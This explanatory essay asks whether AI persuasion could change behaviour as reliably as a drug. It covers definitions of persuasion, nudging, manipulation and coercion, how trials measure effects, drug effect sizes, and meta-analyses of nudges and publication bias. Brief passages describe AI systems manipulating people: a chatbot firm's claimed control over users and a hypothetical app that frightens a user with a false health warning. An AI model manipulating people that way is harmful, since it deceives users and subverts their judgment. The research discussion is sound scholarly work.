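# Could AI change human behaviour as reliably as a drug? The evidence on persuasion and nudging

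## Persuasion, nudging and manipulation, and how their effects are measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do by communicating with them. Examples include chatbots that argue a political case and apps that coach people through a diet. Researchers in computer science, psychology, political science and philosophy study how strongly such systems affect people. One question is whether AI could act on behaviour the way a medicine acts on the body. A doctor who prescribes a well-studied drug has some idea how large its effect will be, how much patients will differ, what a higher dose will do, how long the effect will last and what else the drug will disturb. These five properties (size, consistency across people, dose-response, duration and specificity) can serve as a standard for any kind of influence, although medicines meet it less fully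 than people generally believe.

A system that dependably got people to exercise or take their tablets would be valuable for public health, and many people would choose to use it. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) notes that consumers already seek out persuasion in weight management and educational coaching. The same system would be dangerous in the hands of a seller, a political campaign or a state. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) puts worldwide advertising spending above $700 billion in 2021, about 0.75% of world GDP, and political advertising before the 2020 US election above $14 billion. These figures show clear demand for persuasion, but they don't measure how much behaviour the spending changes.

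Some people in the industry already claim near-total control over users' behaviour. In MIT Technology Review's *We Need to Talk About the Power of AI to Manipulate Humans*, an insider at the chatbot company Cognea wrote that the firm got "every behavioral change" it wanted, and that it could double a client's sales or take users from a few seconds of interaction to an hour or more a day. An insider's recollection is not enough to test this claim, which would require knowing what the same customers would have bought without the chatbot.

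The idea of persuasion by machine is older than today's chatbots. In his book *Persuasive Technology*, B. J. Fogg defined persuasion as "the attempt to change attitudes or behaviors or both". UXmatters' *Persuasion and Manipulation* (2008) noted that this definition allows technology to do what argument had done. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the "nudge" in their 2008 book *Nudge*. Conversational language models, which learn from large bodies of text to reply in fluent prose, later made it possible to adjust an appeal to whatever the person has just said.

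### Four ways to get someone to walk

Suppose a company builds a phone app to get a user named Maya to walk for half an hour every day. The company could design the app in at least four ways.

The app could present Maya with the evidence that walking is good for her heart and answer her objections about time and bad knees. This is **persuasion**, which means changing a person's beliefs or actions by communicating with them. El-Sayed and colleagues call this kind rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, and they use "persuasion" as an umbrella term that also covers manipulation. Some writers reserve the word for the rational kind. Burtell and Woodside count only changes in belief, and they do not require intent, since a system may shift beliefs that its designers never meant to affect. A wide definition that includes actions suits a comparison with medicine better,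 because the outcome of interest is whether Maya walks.

The app could instead put a walk in her calendar at half past five each day and leave it there unless she deletes it. This is a **nudge**, a change in how a choice is presented that alters behaviour without forbidding options or much changing their cost. Thaler and Sunstein's definition, quoted in the explainer *What Is a Nudge?*, adds that a nudge must be "easy and cheap to avoid". Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food isn't, because it removes an option. Maya's appointment is a nudge if she can delete it with one tap. If she had to click through eight screens, it would be closer to what Sunstein calls "sludge", deliberate friction that discourages people from a choice.

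A third design shows Maya a false warning that her phone has recorded an irregular heartbeat, and she walks because she is frightened. This is **manipulation**, influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning, for instance by deceiving or frightening them.

That definition is serviceable, but philosophers have not agreed on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts into three rough families. In the first, manipulation bypasses or undermines reason, perhaps because the target does not notice the influence. But nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss, and most people would call them manipulative. Counting every non-rational influence would be too broad, since it would condemn graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs. The second family treats manipulation as trickery, which describes the invented heartbeat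 very well but nagging badly. The third treats it as pressure that falls short of coercion, which covers nagging but not the heartbeat. Some philosophers conclude that no single definition will cover all the cases. Two research teams studying AI can therefore both report on "manipulation" but count different things.

In the last design the app locks Maya's phone until its step counter reaches 4,000. This is **coercion**, getting someone to act by force or threat, or by removing the alternatives. Among the accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* is that of J. R. Lucas, for whom force includes preventing a person, in spite of all her efforts, from doing something she wants to do and otherwise could have done. The philosopher Joseph Raz drew the contrast with manipulation in terms of options: coercion interferes with them, whereas manipulation leaves them in place and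 "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". The false heartbeat leaves Maya free to stay on the sofa. The lock attaches a penalty to staying there. (If Maya had switched the lock on herself, to bind her own future behaviour, it would be hard to call it coercion at all.)

Real systems will mix designs. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. The line between nudges and manipulation is especially contested. Some defenders of nudges argue that choices must always be arranged somehow, so arranging them on purpose adds nothing objectionable. Maya's calendar, for example, must show something at half past five, even if only a blank. In response, the encyclopedia's entry on manipulation gives the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into one another,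 but that does not entitle one of them to shove a rival for a job out of the door as it closes. The example seems to show that deliberate influence is not always excused just because some influence is unavoidable, but it leaves open which nudges are like the shove.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports a set of experiments at Google DeepMind, distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. On this account, manipulation always involves process harm, because it subverts the target's capacity to deliberate. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation succeeds and the resulting belief or action is bad for the person. Maya's false alarm may leave her fitter than before, in which case she has suffered process harm but, apart from the fright, perhaps no outcome harm. The app could also harm her without manipulating her, if it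 used accurate facts and fair arguments to persuade her to walk on a foot with an undetected fracture. The distinction matters legally because Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues describe it, prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

It also limits what an experiment can show. A step counter records the same 4,000 steps whether Maya responded to evidence or to a lie. Akbulut and colleagues use the term "persuasive efficacy" when they measure changes in belief and behaviour, because both honest and manipulative cues may have contributed.

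### How researchers measure an effect

**Randomisation and control groups.** People who install walking apps tend to want to walk already, so users of the walking app may walk more than other people even if the app does nothing. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by assigning the app by chance. With enough participants, the two groups will be alike on average in motivation, health and everything else, so any later difference larger than chance would produce is the effect of the app. That effect is always relative to what the control group received. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had their control group chat with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling or antibiotics, which rules out any influence from simply talking to a machine. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs one-sided information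 cards, so their comparison measures only what a conversation adds to one-sided written information, and we would expect a smaller effect. If people drop out of one group at a higher rate than the other, the groups may no longer be alike. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found some sign of this among the 2% to 4% of participants who left after assignment. The main results held when they re-ran the analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind.

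**Attitudes and behaviour.** An attitudinal effect is a change in what people say they think, and a behavioural effect is a change in what researchers observe them do. Maya may raise her rating of daily exercise from 60 to 75 out of 100 and still not exercise. Most experiments on AI persuasion have measured only attitudes, which are easy to collect within a survey. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured both, using a strict test of behaviour. They counted a participant as having signed a petition only if that person went to a separate website, entered a real name and email address and clicked to sign. They found no evidence that the versions of the conversation that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. An attitudinal result is therefore a poor substitute for a behavioural one, and even signing a petition, which takes a minute and happens once, is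 very different from taking a daily walk.

The unit **percentage point** (pp) has two meanings in this literature, and confusing them makes AI look either much stronger or much weaker than it is. For actions, it refers to the share of people who act. In the second of the 2026 experiments, the AI conversations raised petition signing by 19.7 pp, or about 20 extra signatures for every 100 people. That is roughly one extra signature for every five conversations, and medical researchers would call the five the "number needed to treat". For attitudes, one pp usually means one point of average movement on a scale from 0 to 100, so an effect of 10 pp does not mean that 10% of people changed their minds. Suppose that anyone above 50 on the scale agrees with a proposal. The average among 100 people rises by 10 points if they all move from 30 to 40, in which case nobody has changed sides. It rises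 by the same amount if they all move from 45 to 55, in which case everybody has, or if ten people move from 0 to 100 and the other ninety don't move, in which case 10% have.

**Standardised mean differences.** Studies that use different scales need a common unit. The usual one is the standardised mean difference (SMD, or *d*), the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores:

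*d* = (average of treated group − average of control group) / standard deviation

If app users walk 600 steps a day more than the control group, and individuals differ with a standard deviation of 3,000 steps, then *d* is 0.2. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, the average app user would walk further than about 58% of the control group, against 50% if the app did nothing, and the two distributions would overlap by about 92%. The measure's weakness is that it depends on how much people vary. The same 600 steps would give a *d* of 0.4 among people with more similar habits and a standard deviation of 1,500. Studies also calculate it differently. Hackenburg and colleagues reported a gain of 0.15 standardised units in support for the petitions, having divided each person's change by the spread of scores before the conversation. Although 0.15 and 19.7 pp come from the same participants, the two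 figures alone don't show which effect is larger.

**Publication bias** makes the average effect in published studies too high, because journals and authors tend to publish positive results more readily than null ones. For example, a reminder to walk might truly raise the share of walkers by 2 pp, and many teams might test it in small trials, each with a standard error of 3 pp. By the usual convention, a trial is statistically significant only if its estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, here about 5.9 pp. If only the significant positive trials are published, every published estimate will be at least 5.9 pp, nearly three times the true effect, even if all the researchers are honest. Preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their planned sample and analysis before they collect data, makes missing or altered results easier to spot and lets readers separate planned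 tests from later discoveries. The 2026 comparison of attitudes with signatures, for instance, was exploratory in the first experiment and preregistered for the second.

**Averages and individuals.** A randomised experiment tests each person in only one condition, so it can estimate the average effect but not the effect on each individual. Suppose that 40% of the control group walk daily and 50% of the app users do. The app may have got ten people in every hundred walking and left the other ninety unaffected, or it may have got fifty walking who otherwise would not have and put off forty who otherwise would. The two percentages are consistent with either explanation, or anything in between. Comparing subgroups narrows the range somewhat, but still gives only averages. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an average effect on attitudes of 9.4 points overall and 15.2 among people who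 had initially disagreed with the message, and in the 2026 experiments the effects on signing were mainly among people who already supported the cause. To learn how one particular person responds, researchers can switch a treatment on and off several times. This is feasible with a short-acting pill or a calendar reminder, but much harder with an argument, because the person will remember it after it is withdrawn.

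## How large, reliable and precise the effects of medicines are

People who compare AI with a drug usually imagine something strong, dependable and easy to control. A drug can have one of these properties and lack another, and each of the five criteria needs its own kind of evidence.

- **Size** is how far a treatment moves the average outcome, compared with a control group. Randomised trials measure it, and a meta-analysis pools many trials into one estimate. The outcome should be something the patient cares about, such as pain or survival, and not only a number on a laboratory report.
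- **Consistency across people** is how little the effect differs from one person to the next. An average cannot show this. The best evidence comes from giving and withdrawing the treatment several times in the same people.
- **Dose-response** is a regular relation between how much of the treatment people receive and how large the effect is. To establish it, researchers randomly assign people to different doses.
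- **Duration** covers how long the effect lasts during treatment and what happens when treatment stops.
- **Specificity** means that the treatment changes its target and little else, which researchers can learn only by measuring outcomes that nobody intended.

### How large the effects are

*Putting the efficacy of psychiatric and general medicine medication into perspective* (Leucht, Hierl and colleagues, 2012) collected meta-analyses of 48 drugs for 20 medical diseases and 16 drugs for 8 psychiatric disorders. The total is 94 meta-analyses in the abstract but 127 in the results section, with 94 for the medical drugs and 33 for the psychiatric ones. Most of the comparisons were with a placebo, a dummy treatment that lets researchers subtract the improvement due to the passage of time or the patient's expectations.

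The median standardised mean difference (SMD) was 0.37 for the medical drugs and 0.41 for the psychiatric drugs. If scores follow a bell curve, an SMD of 0.4 means that the average patient on the drug does better than about 66% of the placebo group, and that the two groups' scores overlap by about 84%.

Effects vary widely around that median, as these examples from the 2012 review show. The number needed to treat is one divided by the difference between the two percentages.

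| Treatment and outcome | Placebo | Drug | Number needed to treat | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proton pump inhibitors: reflux disease of the gullet in remission at 8 weeks | 28.3% | 83.2% | about 2 | 1.39 |
| Antibiotics: bladder infection cured | 25.7% | 61.8% | about 3 | 0.85 |
| Sumatriptan: free of migraine pain after 2 hours | 8.5% | 29.5% | about 5 | 0.41 |
| Antipsychotics: mania improved at 3 weeks | 30.8% | 49.9% | about 5 | 0.44 |
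| Newer antipsychotics: schizophrenia improved at about 9 weeks | 23.7% | 40.6% | about 6 | 0.43 |
| Paroxetine: depression improved at 7 to 8 weeks | 42.4% | 53.2% | about 9 | 0.24 |
| Statins: major cardiovascular event within 5 years | 17.8% | 14.1% | about 27 | 0.15 |

The row for mania shows how the number needed to treat works. About five in ten patients improve after taking an antipsychotic for three weeks, compared with about three in ten on placebo. The drug therefore produces two extra improvements for every ten patients treated, or one in five. This is an ordinary result for an effective medicine, even though about half the patients who take it don't reach the trials' threshold for improvement. Some of those patients may still get a little better.

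The AI conversations that got people to sign a petition also had a number needed to treat of five. But the effects are not equally important, because signing a petition takes a minute and mania can put a person in hospital. Leucht and colleagues similarly asked readers to treat their own comparison only as a "qualitative perspective", because a small effect on a fatal disease matters more than a large effect on a passing rash. Treatments also differ in how much improvement is possible. Among people without known cardiovascular disease, aspirin lowers the yearly rate of cardiovascular events from 0.57% to 0.51%. Around 1,400 people must take it for a year to prevent one event, and even a perfect drug could have prevented fewer than six events per thousand people a year.

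In *How effective are common medications*, Leucht, Helfer and colleagues (2015) looked at the 20 most common types of drug therapy in the United States. Differences larger than one standard deviation were uncommon. Following a convention from quality-of-life research, they took half a standard deviation as the smallest difference that matters to patients. Only 11 of the 17 treatments they assessed reached that threshold, and for four of those 11 the evidence was about a surrogate outcome, a measurement such as blood pressure or blood sugar that stands in for what the patient cares about.

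Surrogate measures can make drugs look stronger than they are. Statins cut cholesterol by about 30%, but over five years they reduce deaths only from 9.7% to 8.5%. Metformin, a common drug for type 2 diabetes, lowers blood sugar strongly. The 2012 review reported that it reduced mortality from 22% to 15%, based on one trial, but the 2015 review used a newer meta-analysis and found no evidence that it reduces mortality. An attitude score is related to behaviour much as cholesterol is to heart attacks, so showing that an AI system changes attitudes a lot does not show that it changes behaviour, which is harder.

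A drug's measured effect depends partly on who takes it and how researchers run the trial. In a large American trial from 1964, 69% of patients with schizophrenia responded to antipsychotics and 24% to placebo, a gap of 45 percentage points. In later trials of newer antipsychotics, the pooled gap was 17 or 18 percentage points. Leucht and colleagues suggest that declines of this kind occurred partly because early researchers had weaker methods and may have published more selectively, and partly because later ones struggled to recruit severely ill patients and enrolled some volunteers who had answered an advertisement for free medication.

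### Drugs that act on mood and behaviour

For judging whether AI could change behaviour, psychiatric drugs are a closer comparison than antibiotics. Antidepressants are especially well studied. I.M. Matters' *Antidepressant data show only small improvement over placebo, meta-analysis finds* (2022) describes an analysis of 232 trials, with 73,388 participants, that drug developers submitted to the US regulator between 1979 and 2016. On the Hamilton scale, a checklist of depressive symptoms scored from 0 to 52, patients on a drug improved 1.75 points more than patients on placebo. Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller (2020), in *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression*, put the average difference at about 2 points and judged it too small to be clinically relevant.

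Patients and doctors may easily think these drugs work much better than they do. Munkholm, Winkelbeiner and Homan (2020), in *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults*, simulated a trial of the antidepressant sertraline using realistic figures from an earlier meta-analysis. Patients start with a depression score of 25 points and finish with an average of 12.5 on the drug or 14.5 on placebo. A typical patient on sertraline sees her score fall by half, but she cannot see that, on average, 10.5 of those 12.5 points would have gone on placebo too.

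Drugs for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) do considerably better. The 2012 review reports SMDs of 0.78 for the stimulant methylphenidate, 1.00 for amphetamines, which are also stimulants, and 0.64 for the non-stimulant atomoxetine. An SMD of 0.78 means that the average treated patient scores better than about 78% of the placebo group. These are large effects on everyday behaviour. However, the methylphenidate figure comes from teachers' ratings of hyperactivity in 22 trials, which had 963 participants in total and lasted 3.3 weeks on average. The review's last literature search was in May 2009, and newer trials may well give lower figures, as they have for other psychiatric drugs.

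### Whether anyone can tell who responded

When doctors say that a patient "responded" to an antidepressant, they usually mean that the patient's score fell by at least half. Watching one patient improve can't show that the drug caused the improvement, although the word "responded" suggests that it did. As with the walking app, an ordinary two-group trial can't show which patients improved because of the drug either. In the figures for mania, between 19% and 50% of patients could be people who would improve on the drug but not on placebo, depending on how many patients the drug prevents from getting better.

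The number needed to treat depends on how many extra patients cross the threshold for response, so it doesn't show how many benefit. Paroxetine's "about 9" is often misread as meaning that one patient in nine benefits and the other eight take the drug for nothing. The sertraline figures can show the problem if we assume that everybody starts at 25, that final scores are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 8, and that the drug lowers every patient's score by exactly 2 points more than placebo would. If a patient "responds" by finishing at 12.5 or below, 50% of the drug group and about 40% of the placebo group will respond. The number needed to treat will then be ten, even though every patient on the drug received the same small benefit.

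A crossover trial comes closer to the individual, because each patient takes both the drug and the placebo in turn. One round is still not enough. Depression fluctuates by itself, so a patient may score better in the drug month by luck. What researchers observe in each patient is a sum of three parts:

observed difference = average effect + this patient's own departure from the average + chance fluctuation

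A single crossover cannot separate a patient's own departure from the average effect from random fluctuation. If researchers repeat the cycle, the departure should recur and the fluctuation should not. *Inter-individual differences in the blood pressure lowering effects of dietary nitrate* reports a repeated crossover trial of this kind and criticises earlier researchers for drawing false conclusions by counting "responders" only in the treated group. Repeated crossovers suit fast-acting drugs for stable conditions, but are poorly suited to antidepressants, which take weeks to work and can cause prolonged withdrawal effects when stopped.

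**Comparing the spread of outcomes** in ordinary trials indirectly tests whether a drug works better for some patients than for others. If a drug helps some patients a great deal and others not at all, scores should usually vary more in the drug group than in the placebo group. The variability ratio (VR) is the standard deviation in the drug group divided by that in the placebo group. Munkholm and colleagues calculated it from 222 antidepressant trials with 61,144 patients and got 0.98 for final scores and 1.00 for changes in score. Volkmann and colleagues also found a ratio very close to 1, in 169 trials. Munkholm and colleagues concluded that it may be most reasonable to assume that the average effect applies to each patient. If so, psychiatrists have very little basis for matching antidepressants to individuals.

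McCutcheon, Pillinger and colleagues (2022), in *Reappraising the variability of effects of antipsychotic medication in schizophrenia*, showed that this inference depends on a hidden assumption. Let ρ be the correlation, across patients, between how much they would improve on placebo and how much the drug adds. Then

SD of the drug's effects = SD of improvement on placebo × (√(VR² − 1 + ρ²) − ρ)

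If VR is 1 and ρ is zero or positive, the right-hand side is zero and every patient gets the same benefit. If ρ is negative, the benefit varies between patients. For ρ = −0.32, the value that McCutcheon and colleagues preferred, its standard deviation is 0.64 times that of improvement on placebo. A negative correlation is plausible because a patient who would recover fully on placebo cannot benefit further from the drug. The drug then helps most the patients who would have done worst on placebo, which brings patients' scores closer together and hides the variation in benefit.

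Munkholm and colleagues knew of this exception but thought it unlikely, since the two influences on the spread would have to cancel exactly. That requirement seems too strict, because the trials measure the ratio with some error, so approximate cancellation would be enough.

Using this method on 66 antipsychotic trials with 17,202 patients, McCutcheon and colleagues estimated an average benefit of 8.6 points on a standard scale of schizophrenia symptoms, with a standard deviation of 13.5 points between patients. A quarter of patients would gain 17.7 points or more, and another quarter would do at least half a point worse than on placebo, many of them much worse. *Understanding variability* notes that an earlier meta-analysis of the same patients had reported lower variability on antipsychotics than on placebo. The earlier paper interpreted this as a sign that the drugs affect patients fairly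 uniformly. The two papers used nearly the same data but made different assumptions about ρ.

The new estimate is uncertain. McCutcheon and colleagues measured ρ in three ways. In two of them, the same placebo score is added to one quantity and subtracted from the other, so chance error in that score would by itself create a negative correlation. Their preferred value came from the third method, which is less exposed to this problem but uses a single trial with only 88 placebo patients. The disagreement over antidepressants is also unresolved. *The Case for Antidepressants in 2022* cites a statistical model in which about 20% of patients benefit from escitalopram and would not have benefited from placebo, but such a model must assume something about how each patient would have fared on the treatment they did not receive.

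The clearest evidence of individual differences comes from blood pressure. *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study* (Sundström, Lind and colleagues, 2018) describes the plan for a double-blind trial in which each patient would take four common drugs in random order and repeat two of them. *Heterogeneity in blood pressure response to 4 antihypertensive drugs* (2023) gives the results from 270 patients and 1,468 treatment periods, typically eight weeks long. Some patients did consistently better on one drug and some on another. Giving all patients their own best drug could lower systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) by a further 4.4 mmHg on average. Patients' responses differed between certain types of drug, but lisinopril and candesartan, which act on the same hormonal system, were close to interchangeable.

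So drugs can have real and useful individual effects, but finding them took more than a year of switching tablets under supervision. In *Which antihypertensive medication provides best blood pressure-lowering effect*, the cardiologist Watson comments that it is still difficult to tell which drug will suit a given patient. She bases her choice on the patient's age, race, diet and preference.

### Dose, duration and side effects

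Doctors can usually get more effect from a drug by giving more of it, up to a point. The simplest textbook curve is

effect = maximum effect × dose / (dose + D₅₀)

where D₅₀ is the dose that gives half the maximum. Twice that dose gives two-thirds of the maximum and four times gives 80%, so each doubling adds less than the one before. Blood pressure drugs follow roughly this pattern. In trials they lower systolic pressure by 9.4 mmHg on average. According to Rosenfluh's *Antihypertensiva individuelle Auswahl kann Behandlungserfolg verbessern*, the 4.4 mmHg from choosing each patient's best drug is about what doubling the dose of a first drug would add, and about half of what adding a second drug would achieve. Doubling the dose therefore gives perhaps half as much effect again, not twice as much.

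A stronger effect on a drug's target is not always better for the patient. Leucht and colleagues cite a trial with 10,251 diabetic patients in which aggressive treatment lowered blood sugar more than standard care but raised the death rate. Still, a known dose-response curve is one of the advantages of medicines, because a doctor can start low, raise the dose in fixed steps and expect a change in a known direction. It isn't obvious what the unit of dose would be for an argument or a reminder.

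The effects of many drugs last only while people take them. Relapse-prevention trials typically take patients who are stable on a drug and switch some of them to placebo. Among patients with schizophrenia, 57% relapsed on placebo within about ten months, compared with 22% on an antipsychotic. For antidepressants the figures were 41% and 18%. These gaps are much larger than those in short-term trials, but stopping the drug may itself cause some of the relapses. With lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, 81% of patients relapsed on placebo and 36% on the drug. The gap was smaller, 61% against 40%, in a second meta-analysis that left out trials in which patients stopped lithium suddenly.

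Many patients don't keep taking their tablets. Sundström and colleagues describe adherence to blood pressure drugs as low, probably partly because of side effects. ReachMD's *Decision Support Tool Personalizes Antidepressant Treatment in MDD* (2026) reports a randomised trial of PETRUSHKA, a computer tool that helps doctors choose an antidepressant for each patient. By eight weeks, 27% of patients in usual care had stopped their antidepressant, compared with 17% of those whose doctors had the tool. The trial was not double-blind and much of its data was missing, so the benefit of the tool is uncertain. At the usual-care rate of stopping, a drug that helps an extra 20 in every 100 people who take it, and does nothing for those who quit, would help fewer than 15 in every 100 who are prescribed it.

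**Side effects** show most clearly that medicines are imprecise, because a drug's effect on its target is only part of its effect on the patient. Aspirin prevents some heart attacks and strokes in healthy people but causes enough major bleeding that the death rate is the same with and without it. Long-acting inhalers improved lung function in asthma, but in a trial with 26,000 patients they increased deaths from respiratory causes. Both drugs are still useful, and doctors give them to other patients or in other combinations.

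Drugs that influence behaviour are also imprecise because they alter a general state, and what the person then does depends on everything else in his life. Methylphenidate can make a child less restless, but it cannot make him do his homework. Varenicline reduces the craving for nicotine, and semaglutide reduces appetite. Words are more specific than any medicine because they can name the exact act, place and time, although people may not do as the words suggest.

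### The popular image and the average drug

Leucht and colleagues note in the 2015 review that doctors may wrongly believe that all patients respond to drugs and none to placebo. AI could be held to the standard of an idealised drug, one that has a large effect, works on nearly everyone, strengthens in proportion to the dose, persists and disturbs nothing else. A few treatments, such as proton pump inhibitors, come close to this standard in the size of their effect. But about one patient in six on proton pump inhibitors is not in remission at eight weeks, and many patients relapse after stopping. Hardly any medicine would meet all five criteria.

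The average drug, with a standardised mean difference (SMD) of about 0.4, is much easier to match than the popular image of a drug. The number needed to treat is often between five and ten for a drug that relieves symptoms, and may be in the dozens or hundreds for a preventive one. A drug's benefits may fade when people stop taking it, and nobody can predict with confidence which patients it will help. An AI system could match the average drug's effect size and still be nothing like the popular image.

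Researchers do know the average effects of medicines precisely. The estimate of 1.75 points for antidepressants has a 95% confidence interval from 1.63 to 1.86, so this small effect is known to within about a tenth of a point, at least for the kinds of patients who enter trials. Researchers achieved this precision by giving standard doses of unchanging substances to tens of thousands of people and measuring the results on comparable scales. An influence whose content changes from one conversation to the next, or with each new version of a model, would be much harder to measure as precisely, even if its average effect were larger.

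## How well nudges work, and how predictably

A nudge, like a tablet and unlike a conversation, can be identical for everyone who receives it. A tax office can post the same letter to 10,000 people and send nothing to 10,000 others. Nudges are therefore a good first test of whether influence on behaviour can have effects as large and predictable as a medicine's.

### How the main kinds work

Suppose a clinic wants more patients to have a flu vaccination. It could send a *reminder*, such as a text message the day before, which helps a patient who means to come but forgets, but not one who has decided against the vaccine. *Simplification* means shortening the letter, moving the telephone number to the top or filling in most of the form in advance. This matters most for people who would otherwise give up halfway. For *social comparison*, the clinic tells a patient that most people in her street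 have had the vaccine. She may take this as evidence that vaccination is sensible, or she may just dislike being the odd one out. For a *planning prompt*, the clinic asks her to write down the day, time and place. Psychologists call the resulting plan an implementation intention, and the clinic hopes it will bring the vaccination to mind when the time comes.

A *default* changes what happens if the person does nothing. An employer sets one by enrolling new staff in a pension unless they object. Defaults work partly because switching takes effort and people put it off, and partly because many people read the default as advice. The clinic can't set a true default for vaccination, because a patient who does nothing will stay unvaccinated even if the clinic has booked them an appointment. Similarly, putting a walk in Maya's calendar doesn't make her take it.

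Reviewers often sort nudges into three types, as *The effectiveness of nudge-based physical activity interventions in frail older adults* does. Simplification and social comparison change the information people use to decide. Defaults change the structure of the decision. Reminders and prompts to make a commitment help people with a decision they have already made or are about to make.

*Emotion Beyond Bias* (Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether they decide automatically or deliberately, or on whether anyone tells them about the nudge. This contradicts the usual theory that nudges act on fast, automatic thinking and bypass reflection. If so, a nudge is better at getting people to do what they already want than at changing what they want, which limits its effect. For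 example, if 20% of patients would come for a vaccine anyway and 60% don't want it, even an excellent reminder can only influence the remaining 20%.

### What two government nudge units found

In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared nudges reported in academic journals with nudges that governments had used on the public. The government data came from two "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science to public services: the Office of Evaluation Sciences, which works with US federal agencies, and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which worked mainly with cities. According to the 2020 working-paper version, these records are valuable because both units had logged every trial since 2015, whatever the result, and 87% of the trials had never appeared in a paper. One trial tested a letter encouraging members of the armed forces to re-enrol in a savings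 plan, and another tested a postcard asking residents to repair homes that didn't meet the building code.

The comparison covers trials with a control group, a yes-or-no outcome and no financial incentive. It leaves out defaults, which only one of the units' trials tested.

| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials (nudges tested) | 26 (74) | 126 (243) |
| People | 505,337 | over 23 million |
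| Median number of people receiving each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Share who acted without a nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average increase from a nudge | 8.7 pp | 1.4 pp |
| People reached per extra action | about 11 | about 71 |
| Approximate SMD | 0.23 | 0.05 |

The last row uses a standard conversion from two percentages to a standardised mean difference. If *p*₁ is the share who act with the nudge and *p*₀ the share who act without it, then

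*d* = (√3 / π) × [ln(*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀))]

By this measure, the average government nudge has about a third of the effect of a statin (0.15). Its outcome may also matter less, such as a returned form rather than a prevented heart attack. But an extra letter or email costs almost nothing, and a mailing to a million people that raised the response rate by 1.4 percentage points would bring in 14,000 more forms.

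DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap between 8.7 and 1.4 pp to selective publication in the journals, which small trials made worse. In the working paper, the median journal trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 6.3 pp, which implies a standard error of about 2.25 pp and a significance threshold of about 4.4 pp. If the nudge truly adds 1.4 pp, such a trial has about a 9% chance of a significant positive result, and that result would overstate the effect at least threefold. The median nudge-unit trial had the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 pp, so its threshold was below 0.6 pp and an accurate estimate of 1.4 pp would be well above it.

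The journal results show the pattern such a filter would produce. More than four times as many papers had a best result just above the usual threshold for significance as just below it. The units' records showed no such jump. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that researchers wrote up and published only about one in ten trials without a significant result. Correcting for this lowered the journal average to 3.2 pp, with a standard error of 1.9. The published version's estimate that publication bias accounts for 70% of the gap is better than the working paper's conclusion that it could account for all of it, because the 70% comes from a fuller model.

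Most of the remaining gap comes from differences between the nudges. Academics more often used face-to-face contact or redesigned the choice, while the nudge units sent letters and emails and measured outcomes later. Having academics on the team made no visible difference. Federal trials with university researchers had an average effect of 1.0 pp, the same as federal trials overall, and the Behavioural Insights Team averaged 1.7 pp without them.

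DellaVigna and Linos think 1.4 percentage points is probably a lower bound on what behavioural science can do, because it excludes defaults and averages all the nudges in each trial, whereas an agency could adopt only the best one. Their point about defaults seems right. But adopting the best nudge would help less than its trial result suggests, because the top result is often partly due to luck.

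### The dispute over the average

A 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and reported a much larger average, a *d* of 0.43. If that estimate is accurate, the typical nudge would be about as strong as the typical psychiatric drug (median effect 0.41). Other researchers objected in the same journal within months, and the dispute continues.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, re-analysed the data using robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which fits many models at once. Some of the models estimate how much more likely statistically significant results are to be published than non-significant ones. Others use the tendency of imprecise studies to report larger effects to estimate what a study with no sampling error would have found. The method then gives most weight to the models that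 predict the data best. The table shows the resulting average effects, with 95% credible intervals, for the three families of nudge.

| | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, using only the most precise result from each study |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.24) |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) |
| Structure, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) |
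| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.12) |

The "no evidence" in the paper's title means a lack of evidence for an average effect, which is different from evidence that the average is zero. For all nudges together, the data were about equally probable with and without an average effect, and in the analysis of the most precise results they were about three times as probable with one. The case for a zero average is much stronger for information and assistance nudges, where the data were about 34 times and 9 times as probable without an average effect. For structural nudges, the data don't settle whether there is an average effect.

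Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections to the same data and got averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08, but they were more interested in how much the effects varied. If we assume severe publication bias, the average is 0.08, but 95% of the effects would still lie within one standard deviation either side of it, from a large effect in the wrong direction to a very large one in the right direction. The average would then be of little use to anyone planning a particular nudge.

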